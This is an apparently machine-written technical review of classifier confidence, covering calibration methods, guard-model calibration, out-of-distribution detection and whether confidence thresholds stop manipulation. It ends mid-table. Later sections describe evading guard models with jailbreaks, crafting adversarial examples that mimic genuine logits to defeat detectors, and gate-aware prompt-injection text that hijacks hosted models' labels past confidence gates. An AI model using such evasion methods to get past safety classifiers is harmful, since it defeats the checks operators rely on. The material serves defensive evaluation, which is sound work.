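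Some newer image classifiers are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their stated probabilities imply. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older ones on ImageNet. The recent designs were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 9.4%, while the older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 3.8%. An underconfident classifier sends too many correct answers to review, which wastes money but is usually safer than overconfidence.

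Language models used as classifiers are still mostly overconfident. All six general-purpose models in Hu's test were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.126 to 0.368, though these were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Hu also asked each model to rate its confidence in writing from 1 to 10. These ratings had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for every model, but they were worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Token probabilities are the better starting point for a confidence threshold because an operator can correct their scale afterwards.

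*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the written confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Calibration generally improved with more reasoning effort and larger scale, but newer models weren't always better calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the model releases it examined include dozens of benchmark results but none for calibration, so a customer would struggle to get this information from the developers.

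Poor calibration may be partly due to how developers train language models after the initial stage. Mattei and Loureiro cite evidence that language models are fairly well calibrated after learning to predict text, and that reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both make calibration worse. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a content filter that reasoned before answering gave 99.8% of its answers a probability of almost exactly zero or one. This left almost no intermediate values at which to set a threshold. When the researchers allowed the filter false alarms on only 1% of harmless traffic, it kept about a tenth of its recall. A similar filter that answered without reasoning had an ECE of 4.3%.

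TypeSafe AI sells its decision model Jev as calibrated, and the claim holds better for some question types than for others. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found the probabilities for choice questions well calibrated. On single yes/no questions, Jev was slightly underconfident, so it often gave true statements a probability below 0.5, and a default threshold of 0.5 missed them. When asked separately about each of 28 emotions in a text, Jev answered "yes" too often. It answers each question in isolation, so it can't take into account that a text usually expresses only one or two emotions.

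Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, checked whether Jev's answers to related questions were consistent. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied, and asked a separate yes/no question about each label. The three probabilities should add up to 1, but their average sum was 1.14. When they instead asked Jev to choose among the three labels in one question, a label's probability differed from its yes/no probability by 0.09 on average. A developer who sets a threshold for a choice question should therefore test it again before using it on the yes/no version.

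### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

An operator can correct probabilities after training, without changing the network. For yes/no classifiers, the classic method is Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999. It takes the classifier's score for "yes", z, and replaces the stated probability with

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

The operator finds a and b by minimising log loss on labelled examples that the classifier didn't train on. The number a stretches or shrinks the scores, and b shifts them all towards "yes" or "no". With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a score of 4 goes from a probability of 0.98 to 0.73. A score of 1 goes from 0.73 to 0.38, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

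Temperature scaling drops the shift and works for any number of classes. It divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before softmax:

1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Run the classifier on them once and save the logits.
3. Divide the logits by a trial value of T, apply softmax, and calculate the average log loss.
4. Search for the T that gives the lowest loss.
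5. Use this T for every later input.

The search is easy because the loss has only one minimum, as long as the classifier gets at least one of the examples wrong. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in a fraction of a second. At that temperature, the average loss on the examples equals the average loss expected if the scaled probabilities were correct. An overconfident classifier has a higher loss than its probabilities imply, and raising T removes the difference.

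If the classifier gets every example right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, so the method pushes all top probabilities towards 1. This usually means the operator used too few examples. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping T at 1 or above in such cases, so that scaling can't make the classifier more confident than it was.

A customer of a hosted model can use temperature scaling without seeing the logits. Raising each returned probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum of the results gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by T before the softmax. But if the API rounds a probability to 0, it stays 0 at every temperature.

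Dividing the customer-service logits of 4, 2 and 1 by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0.5. The probabilities change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The label is still "billing", but a gate with a threshold of 0.80 now stops an answer that it used to pass. An operator who changes the temperature has to review every threshold that depends on it.

The table shows ECE before and after temperature scaling. The first four rows come from Guo and colleagues and the last two from Hekler and colleagues, who used a different kind of bin.

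| Classifier and data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 images | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Text network, 20 newsgroup topics | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Text network, Reuters news | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% |

More flexible methods can do worse. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus a constant, which requires fitting 10,100 numbers for 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, it raised the ECE of ResNet-110 from 16.5% to 25.5% because there were too few examples to fit so many numbers. It can also change the predicted label, and Mattei and Loureiro proved that temperature scaling is the only method of this linear kind that never does.

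### Why a new temperature can reorder inputs

Temperature scaling never changes the label, but it can change the order of different inputs' top probabilities, which are what a gate compares. The table gives an example with three classes. Many engineers assume that the order of inputs can't change because the label doesn't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), for example, states that temperature scaling "preserves the *ranking* of predictions", which is guaranteed only for the classes within one input.

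| Input | Logits | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −20 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| B | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Input B has a higher top probability than input A at a temperature of 1, but a lower one at a temperature of 2. The order reverses at about 1.44. This happens because A has one plausible alternative to the leading class and B has two, and raising the temperature makes the gaps between logits matter less and the number of alternatives matter more. If the operator has only enough reviewers to check one of the two inputs, the temperature determines which one they check.

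With two classes, temperature scaling can't change how predictions rank by confidence, because the top probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, and scaling divides every gap by the same number. Hu's moderators had only two options, so their ranking stayed the same.

With more classes, the new order is often slightly better. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), temperature scaling improved the AUROC of most of the 523 ImageNet classifiers tested. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) found that the models that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1. The order can also get worse. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), an unusually high temperature of about 15 lowered a network's AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789. Rabanser and Papernot found that on CIFAR-100 temperature scaling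 improved ECE but barely changed the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. They got a larger improvement in that trade-off by averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks, which can change the order much more.

Calibration alone therefore prevents few errors. In *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025), a different calibration method reduced the number of mistakes on 310 cases from 52 to 51. Sending the 107 least certain cases to review left 14 mistakes among the other 203, which cut the error rate from 16.8% to 6.9%.

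### What miscalibration costs

Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.95 when a review costs $2 and an error costs $40. If 1,000 answers have a stated probability of 0.95 but only 80% are right, accepting them without review leads to 200 errors and costs $8,000. Reviewing them all would cost $2,000, which is $6,000 less.

With two classes, a temperature of about 2.1 would turn the stated 0.95 into 0.80, and the rule would send these answers to review. If that temperature is right for all the classifier's answers, the operator could get the same result by keeping the original probabilities and raising the threshold to about 0.998. Recalibrating is more convenient when costs change often, because the operator can calculate each new threshold from the costs.

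Underconfidence also costs money. If 1,000 answers have a stated probability of 0.90 but 99% are right, the rule sends them all to review for $2,000. Acting on them without review would lead to ten errors, costing $400.

### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier that labels the messages going into a chatbot, or the replies coming out, as safe or unsafe. Most guards are language models. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for user messages (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). Several of the guards, including WildGuard, gave most of their answers a probability above 0.90.

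The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. The first version of Llama-Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of user messages and 68.1% on another. Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the replies. Llama-Guard2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies from Qwen and 39.4% on replies from Zephyr, so a company that replaces its chatbot may need to recalibrate its guard.

Liu and colleagues tried two main corrections. First, they fitted one temperature per guard on a small dataset, XSTest, and used it on all the other datasets. The second correction, contextual calibration, needs no labelled examples. They took the guard's probabilities for an empty message and divided its later probabilities by these to remove any built-in bias towards "safe" or "unsafe". The table shows average ECEs.

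| Guard and task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard, messages | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama-Guard3, messages | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| WildGuard, messages | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama-Guard, replies | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Neither method helped much, and both made the best guard for replies worse. Hu reduced the ECE of general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 by fitting a single temperature for each model. The two studies differed in both the models and the examples used for fitting. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the test items and measured the result on the other half, so both halves contained the same mixture. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one dataset and mostly measured the results on others, which is closer to the situation of an operator with no labelled examples of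 its own traffic.

Guards are still better calibrated on average than general-purpose language models. The four that Hu tested had a mean ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. They also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. An accurate guard isn't always well calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guards but made far more mistakes at over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average ECE, 0.0875.

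### When the data change

A fitted temperature is reliable only for inputs like those in the calibration set. Deployed inputs commonly differ in how often each class occurs. Suppose an operator calibrates a guard on a set in which half the messages are harmful, as in Hu's benchmark, and then uses it on traffic in which 10% are. In the calibration set, messages with a stated probability of 0.95 for "harmful" had odds of 19 to 1 of being harmful. In the traffic, harmful messages are nine times rarer relative to harmless ones, so the odds fall to 19 to 9, and only 68% of messages with that stated probability are harmful. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the figure is 16%.

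This calculation assumes that harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before. If they do, the operator can correct the probabilities by subtracting a constant from the logit for "harmful" (2.2 for a change from 50% to 10%). Platt scaling can make this correction because it can add or subtract a constant, but temperature scaling can't. Decision models have the same problem. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) concludes that their advantages over other classifiers depend partly on how common each class is in use, and cites an audit of 28 papers that lists calibration under changed conditions as an open problem.

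Changes to the inputs can also affect calibration. Hekler and colleagues tested image classifiers on photographs with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. Accuracy fell faster than confidence, which made the older, already overconfident networks more overconfident. The recent networks started out underconfident, so their calibration improved at first.

Temperature scaling removed that margin. It corrects an underconfident network by raising its probabilities, and on badly damaged images the raised probabilities were too high. Scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and 0.034 at the fifth. An operator who expects poor-quality images may do better with a slightly underconfident classifier than with one calibrated on clean images. Rabanser and Papernot found that ranking suffers as well. A cancer classifier's confidence was worse at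 separating right answers from wrong ones on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Inputs that belong to none of the classes are a more extreme case, since softmax still assigns them a label.

### Inputs that someone has chosen

Calibration describes an average over ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a calibrated spam filter labels 10,000 emails "not spam" with a probability of 0.99. About 100 of them are spam. A spammer who discovers what one of those 100 looks like can send a million copies, and the filter will mislabel every copy with a stated probability of 0.99. Its ECE on everyone else's email stays the same. A higher threshold leaves fewer such mistakes, but calibration doesn't guarantee that they are hard to find.

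Attackers can also alter inputs until they no longer resemble anything in the calibration set. Liu and colleagues tested guards on jailbreaks, messages written to get past a chatbot's safety rules. WildGuard recognised them well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of its answers were wrong, so confident mistakes can account for no more than about 13 points of the ECE. The rest must come from correct answers whose stated probabilities were too low. An operator who blocked messages automatically only above a high threshold could therefore have sent many correctly recognised attacks to review.

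Very small changes to a message can change a guard's probabilities a lot. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama-Guard3 a message containing only a space, it assigned "safe" a probability of 90.5%. When the message was the single word "unsafe", which is harmless on its own, the probability dropped to 53.1%. If an operator adds known attacks to the calibration set, the new temperature will be fitted to those attacks, and an attacker can then switch to a different attack.

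## Does low confidence reveal inputs unlike the training data?

Low confidence reveals some inputs unlike the training data, mostly the ones that look nothing like it. But a classifier can give a confident answer to an input that belongs to none of its classes, especially if the input resembles one of them. Researchers call catching such inputs out-of-distribution detection. Scores that use the logits or the network's internal values often do better at it than the top probability, though on a hard test from 2026 every score missed most of the unfamiliar images.

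### Why softmax can't answer "none of these"

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, based only on the differences between their logits. The customer-service message got logits of 4, 2 and 1. Suppose a job application gets −2, −4 and −5. These low logits could be a sign that the application fits none of the classes, but the gaps between them are the same as before, so softmax again gives "billing" a probability of 0.84.

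One alternative is a separate yes/no output for each class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, tried this with five sigmoids. A sigmoid turns a logit z into the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) and ignores the other classes. It would turn logits of −2, −4 and −5 into 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject all three.

This helps only if unfamiliar inputs get low logits, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. It needs to learn only the features that separate the two. If a picture of an aeroplane has some features typical of dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a dog.

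### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

An ambiguous input lies between known classes and creates aleatoric uncertainty. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. An unfamiliar input, such as a picture of a shoe sent to a digit classifier, is unlike anything in the training data and creates epistemic uncertainty. Softmax can represent ambiguity by splitting the probability between 1 and 7, but it has no output that means "unfamiliar". The shoe might get the same even split as the ambiguous digit, or a probability of 0.99 for "7".

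*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes networks that were trained on handwritten digits, many of them ambiguous, and then shown pictures of clothing. The entropy of the networks' output probabilities separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of only about 0.84, because ambiguous digits and clothing often had similar entropy. High entropy was correct for the ambiguous digits, but this made it a less reliable sign of clothing.

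Li and colleagues found the same problem with ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes. Classifiers were often unsure which label to choose, although the photographs came from the same collection as the training data. Scores based on this uncertainty distinguished these photographs from photographs of unknown objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers also made the opposite mistake, giving pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, the same range of confidence as ordinary photographs.

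### The top-probability baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They ran trained classifiers on ordinary test inputs and on inputs from other sources, and measured how well the top probability separated the two. The table shows some of their results.

| Training data | Inputs from elsewhere | Their average top probability | AUROC |
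|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |
| Handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 86% | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 0.95 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 65% | 0.75 |

The digit classifier gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, so a threshold of 0.90 could let much of it through. The AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually scored higher. An operator can use this ranking by setting the threshold based on ordinary inputs.

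The top probability also detected ordinary mistakes well, with an AUROC of 0.97 on digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. It is still widely used. AWS's *Beyond the softmax probability* attributes this to how easy the probability is to obtain, but warns that it becomes less reliable on inputs from outside the training domain.

### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for a large family of networks, confidence can approach 100% as inputs move away from the data. A ReLU is the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The rest of a ReLU network consists of weighted sums and simple pooling operations. The network therefore divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions,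 and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing number α, which traces a straight line (a ray) away from the origin:

1. The regions are convex, so the ray can't re-enter one that it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one of them for good.
2. In that region, the gap between the top logit and the logit of any other class j is α × g_j + c_j, where g_j and c_j are constants.
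3. For almost every direction, one class has a logit that grows faster than all the others, so every g_j is positive. The gaps grow without limit and the top probability approaches 1.

With two classes, g = 0.5 and c = 0, the top probability is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. Temperature scaling only delays this rise. With a temperature of 2, α has to be twice as large to reach the same confidence. The proof doesn't apply if two classes have identical slopes in the final region, which is unlikely in a trained network. It also doesn't cover transformers, the design behind most language models, because they use other operations.

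Real images can't go infinitely far from the data because their pixel values have fixed limits. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect appears within those limits. They scaled up random noise images until each classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then moved the pixel values back into the permitted range. Each of the four networks still classified more than 98% of the resulting images with over 95% confidence.

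They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't fall. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, the share of house-number pictures it missed fell from 78.3% to 11.8%. The share missed barely changed (71.5% to 71.1%) for photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data.

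### Scores that use other information

The table gives formulas for five other scores. In these formulas, h is the feature vector, the list of numbers the network calculates just before the logits.

| Score | Formula | Value for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | z_max, the largest of the logits | Low |
| Negative energy | ln[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)] | Low |
| Average logit gap | Σ_i (z_max − z_i) / (K − 1) | Low |
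| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | High |
| Softmax distance | √[Σ_i (p_i − m_i)²] | High |

The maximum logit and the energy keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The negative of the energy is 4.17 for the customer-service message, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, and −1.83 for the job application, with logits of −2, −4 and −5. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) found that the maximum logit did better than earlier methods in all its large-scale tests, some of which had hundreds of classes.

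Liu, Owens and colleagues introduced the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). They showed that the logarithm of the top probability equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels useful information. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

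*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that unfamiliar inputs tend to have flatter logits, which is the basis for the average logit gap. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's features are from the nearest μ_c, the average features of class c in the training data. The covariance matrix S describes how the features normally vary, so a difference counts for less in a direction where large differences are common.

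Customers of a hosted model can't calculate most of these scores, so they have to work with the returned probabilities unless the provider calculates the scores for them. The probabilities determine the logits only up to an added constant, which is enough to calculate the average gap but not the maximum logit or the energy. The Mahalanobis distance requires the network's features and averages from its training data.

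### Answering "unknown"

The softmax distance requires only probabilities and labelled examples. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde (2025), in *Explorations of the Softmax Space*, compute a typical vector for each class by averaging the softmax vectors of its correctly classified training examples. If a new input's vector is too far from the typical vector of its predicted class, the system answers "unknown" and leaves the decision to a person. Their most cautious limit for each class is the smallest distance at which the classifier made a mistake on the training data.

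They also tried a range of fixed limits with a digit classifier. The table shows the results for the digits it was trained on, digits from another collection, handwritten letters and photographs of objects.

| Distance limit | Training digits stopped | Other digits stopped | Letters accepted | Photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 14.0% | 67.2% | 27.2% |
| 0.1 | 6.1% | 27.6% | 47.0% | 6.9% |
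| 0.05 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 38.7% | 3.0% |

The strictest limit stopped nearly all the photographs but accepted more than a third of the letters. Some letters are hard for any method to reject, since a handwritten "z" can look just like a "2". The same limit stopped almost a third of the digits from the other collection, although the classifier had a correct label for each one.

This rule is very similar to an ordinary confidence threshold. If the typical vector is 1 for its own class and 0 for the other nine, a distance of 0.05 corresponds to a top probability between 0.953 and 0.965, depending on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. The typical vectors in the experiment were close to this form, so a threshold of about 0.96 would probably have given similar results.

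### Comparisons at a fixed false alarm rate

Most benchmarks set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs (a clean alarm rate of 5%), and report the missed share, which is the share of outside inputs that it also accepts. Changing the detector's score can affect the missed share and AUROC differently. In Liu and colleagues' 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, using energy instead of the top probability reduced the average missed share from 51% to 33%, but raised the AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919. On pictures of textures, the missed share fell from 59% to 53% even though the AUROC got worse.

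In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 images in its validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small striped fish) labelled "electric ray". They tried 21 scores on eight classifiers. The table shows the share of these images missed when 5% of clean images raise an alarm, with the AUROC in brackets, for one older network (ResNet-50) and two recent ones.

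| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 85.8% (0.718) | 70.5% (0.744) | 80.2% (0.753) |
| Maximum logit | 87.0% (0.718) | 67.8% (0.720) | 71.6% (0.794) |
| Energy | 88.9% (0.715) | 67.2% (0.689) | 70.8% (0.792) |
| Refined Mahalanobis | 80.2% (0.742) | 65.0% (0.842) | 64.4% (0.806) |

The refined Mahalanobis score did best on all three networks, but it still missed about two thirds of the images on the recent networks. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images sent to EVA02-L were like these. Reviewers would catch about 30 of the 100 using the top probability, or about 35 using the refined Mahalanobis score, and in either case they would also have to look at 495 ordinary images. Each share of missed images has a margin of error of up to 3.9 percentage points, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

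Images from outside the known classes are much easier to detect when they look less like those classes. With the best of the 21 scores for each dataset, EVA02-L missed 1.2% of a set of plant photographs and 16.9% of NINCO, another set of images from outside ImageNet's classes. These results are somewhat better than an operator can expect, because an operator has to choose a score before knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

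The best score also depends on the application. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) tested classifiers for crops and food, and found an average missed share of 65.1% with the top probability and 15.7% with a Mahalanobis score. But *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that existing scores, including Mahalanobis, get worse when the training data come from a single narrow field such as medical imaging. An operator should therefore compare scores on its own ordinary inputs and on examples of the unfamiliar inputs it expects.

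Results on text are worse. Li and colleagues tested a language model that was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. When set to flag 5% of clean inputs, scores based on the model's uncertainty missed more than 92% of inputs from a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question, and more than 95% of inputs from SNLI. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so many of those confident answers may have been right. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores for detecting harmful text, and each missed more than 80% of it. Harmful requests often use ordinary words and grammar, so they can look familiar.

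A score that is better at finding unfamiliar inputs may be worse at finding ordinary mistakes. *VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many methods that beat the top probability at detecting unfamiliar inputs are worse than it at separating right answers from wrong ones. An operator who replaces the top probability with energy could catch more unfamiliar inputs but miss more ordinary mistakes. Using both scores, each with its own threshold, avoids that choice but produces false alarms from both.

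### Adding a class for everything else

A developer can also train the classifier with an extra "other" class, so that softmax doesn't have to divide all the probability among the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

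Models that match images with written class names can detect unfamiliar inputs if they are given more names, without extra training examples. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, such as similar species or instruments, and flagged images that matched these names better than the known ones. Across eight models, this lowered the average missed share to 58.6%, from 77.8% with the best score that used only the known names. The "none" option that Snowflake suggests for its decision model is a simpler version of the same idea, but it doesn't give the model specific near matches. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the objects in the 655 images, the missed share fell to 13.8%. Operators would rarely have such a list because they would need to know in advance what people would send.

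## Does a confidence threshold stop deliberate manipulation?

A confidence threshold stops some manipulated inputs, but an attacker who knows about it can often get past it. The attacker changes the label by changing the logits, which also determine the probability. In a November 2026 test of five hosted models, a threshold missed 95% to 100% of the wrong answers that an informed attacker caused on three of them. Instructions that kept the models from trusting the attacker's text worked much better than any check on the probabilities. Randomised smoothing can guarantee a minimum confidence, but only against small changes to the input.

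### Why a wrong answer can be confident

Suppose a two-class fraud classifier gives a payment a logit for "fraudulent" that is 2 higher than the logit for "legitimate". A fraudster who can alter parts of the record has to shift this gap by 2 to reach a tie. To meet a confidence threshold of 0.95, the "legitimate" logit must be ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 higher than the "fraudulent" logit, so the total shift is 4.94. With a threshold of 0.99, it is 6.60. The threshold makes the attack harder, but the fraudster only has to shift the gap further in the same direction.

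With images, an attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how each pixel affects the gap, change every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeat. The result is an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets the wrong label. If the attacker stops as soon as the label changes, the top probability is low and a gate may catch the image, but a few more steps usually raise that probability.

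### Softmax saturation

Beyond a certain point, further steps no longer change the computed probability, because computers store numbers with limited precision. This effect is called softmax saturation. In 32-bit arithmetic, which neural networks commonly use, a two-class classifier's top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits reaches about 17. An API that returns two decimal places shows 1.00 from a gap of about 5.3.

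Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, altered a photograph of an arctic fox in three ways, each of which made an ImageNet classifier label it "radio" with a probability of 1.0. The logits for "radio" were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among genuine images in ImageNet's validation set, the highest logit for any class was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23. The probabilities alone could not be used to detect that the altered images were so far outside the normal range.

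A strong manipulation can also produce low confidence. If an attacker raises the logits of two wrong classes together, those classes share nearly all the probability, and the top probability can stay just above 0.5 however large the logits become. Ozbulak and colleagues made such images with one network and tried them on another. As they kept altering the images, more of them fooled the second network, but the first network's confidence stayed at about 0.6. A high threshold would still stop these images, but an operator can't infer from a confidence of 0.6 that an attack is weak.

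### A limit on the logits

The same researchers proposed checking the logits directly. In Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, the operator collects the top logits of correctly classified training examples for each class and calculates

limit = Q₃ + k × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where a quarter of the logits are below Q₁ and a quarter are above Q₃. If the middle half of a class's logits lies between 12 and 18 and k is 3, the limit is 36, and the system flags any input with a higher logit for that class. With k at 3, the rule flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images in tests on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It costs almost nothing to run but, like the maximum-logit score, isn't available to customers who see only probabilities.

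To measure the benefit, the researchers set k just high enough to avoid all false alarms and recorded the highest logits that their attacks could reach. The limit excluded 26% of this range for handwritten digits, 68% for CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% for ImageNet. These figures show how much of the logit range an attacker has to avoid, not the share of attacks caught. Avoiding it is easy, since a logit in the normal range can already give a probability close to 1. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the rule can keep the logits below the limit, and they recommend the rule only as a first check that takes little computation.

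### Detectors against informed attackers

A more elaborate detector, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2019, adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Noise tends to shift the logits of a manipulated image back towards the correct class. The detector's developers reported that it caught 99% of manipulated CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones.

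Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, tested the detector against an attacker who knew how it worked. They altered images until the logits, both with and without noise, resembled the average logits of genuine images in the wrong class. When set to flag 5% of clean images, the detector had caught more than 96% of ordinary adversarial examples if the noise was strong enough. It caught at most 2.2% of the new ones, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 5% of images at random.

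Retraining didn't solve the problem. A detector trained on the new images caught 62.7% of them at the same alarm rate, but only 1.7% once the attacker targeted that detector as well. Hosseini and colleagues then alternated between attacking and retraining, and the final detector caught 2.9%. They concluded that logit statistics can't be used to detect adversarial examples, which is a broad claim given that they tested one network on one set of small images.

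*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also reports success with the same approach. Ordinary attacks tend to produce images that are either abnormally close to the boundary between classes or classified with abnormally high confidence, but an attacker who knows the defence can match the confidence of genuine images. Matching logits defeated several defences, though it is likely to be less effective on networks trained to resist adversarial examples, because their logits are harder to imitate.

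### A test of five hosted models

Attacks on text classifiers can be much simpler, because anyone who writes part of the input can add text that influences the answer. This is called prompt injection, and it requires no access to the model's weights. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, tested whether a confidence gate stops these attacks. They call an answer a hijack if the added text changes it to the label the attacker wanted.

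They used five hosted systems. Three were language models that can also write text: GPT-6 Luna (through OpenAI's Decisions API), Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash. The other two were the decision models Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14. Each system sorted news articles into four topics and film reviews into positive and negative. The researchers set each gate's threshold on separate clean inputs, using the conformal rank described earlier and a target alarm rate of 5%. They ran the news test twice with different articles. One run used 100 articles for setting the threshold and 200 for testing, and the other used 500 and 400.

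When the researchers added 15 ordinary injected texts to each of 200 other articles, low confidence ranked the hijacks well, with an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.93 on every system. They tested the gates with two fixed texts that require no queries to the model. The writer of the ordinary text needn't know that a gate exists. The writer of the gate-aware text knows that the gate uses confidence, but doesn't know its threshold.

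The table shows how often each text hijacked the answer and what share of those hijacks the gate missed. It excludes articles that already had the attacker's label. Each cell gives the result for the smaller run, then the larger one.

| System | Ordinary text: hijacked | Ordinary text: missed | Gate-aware text: hijacked | Gate-aware text: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60%, 65% | 67%, 36% | 99%, 100% | 99%, 95% |
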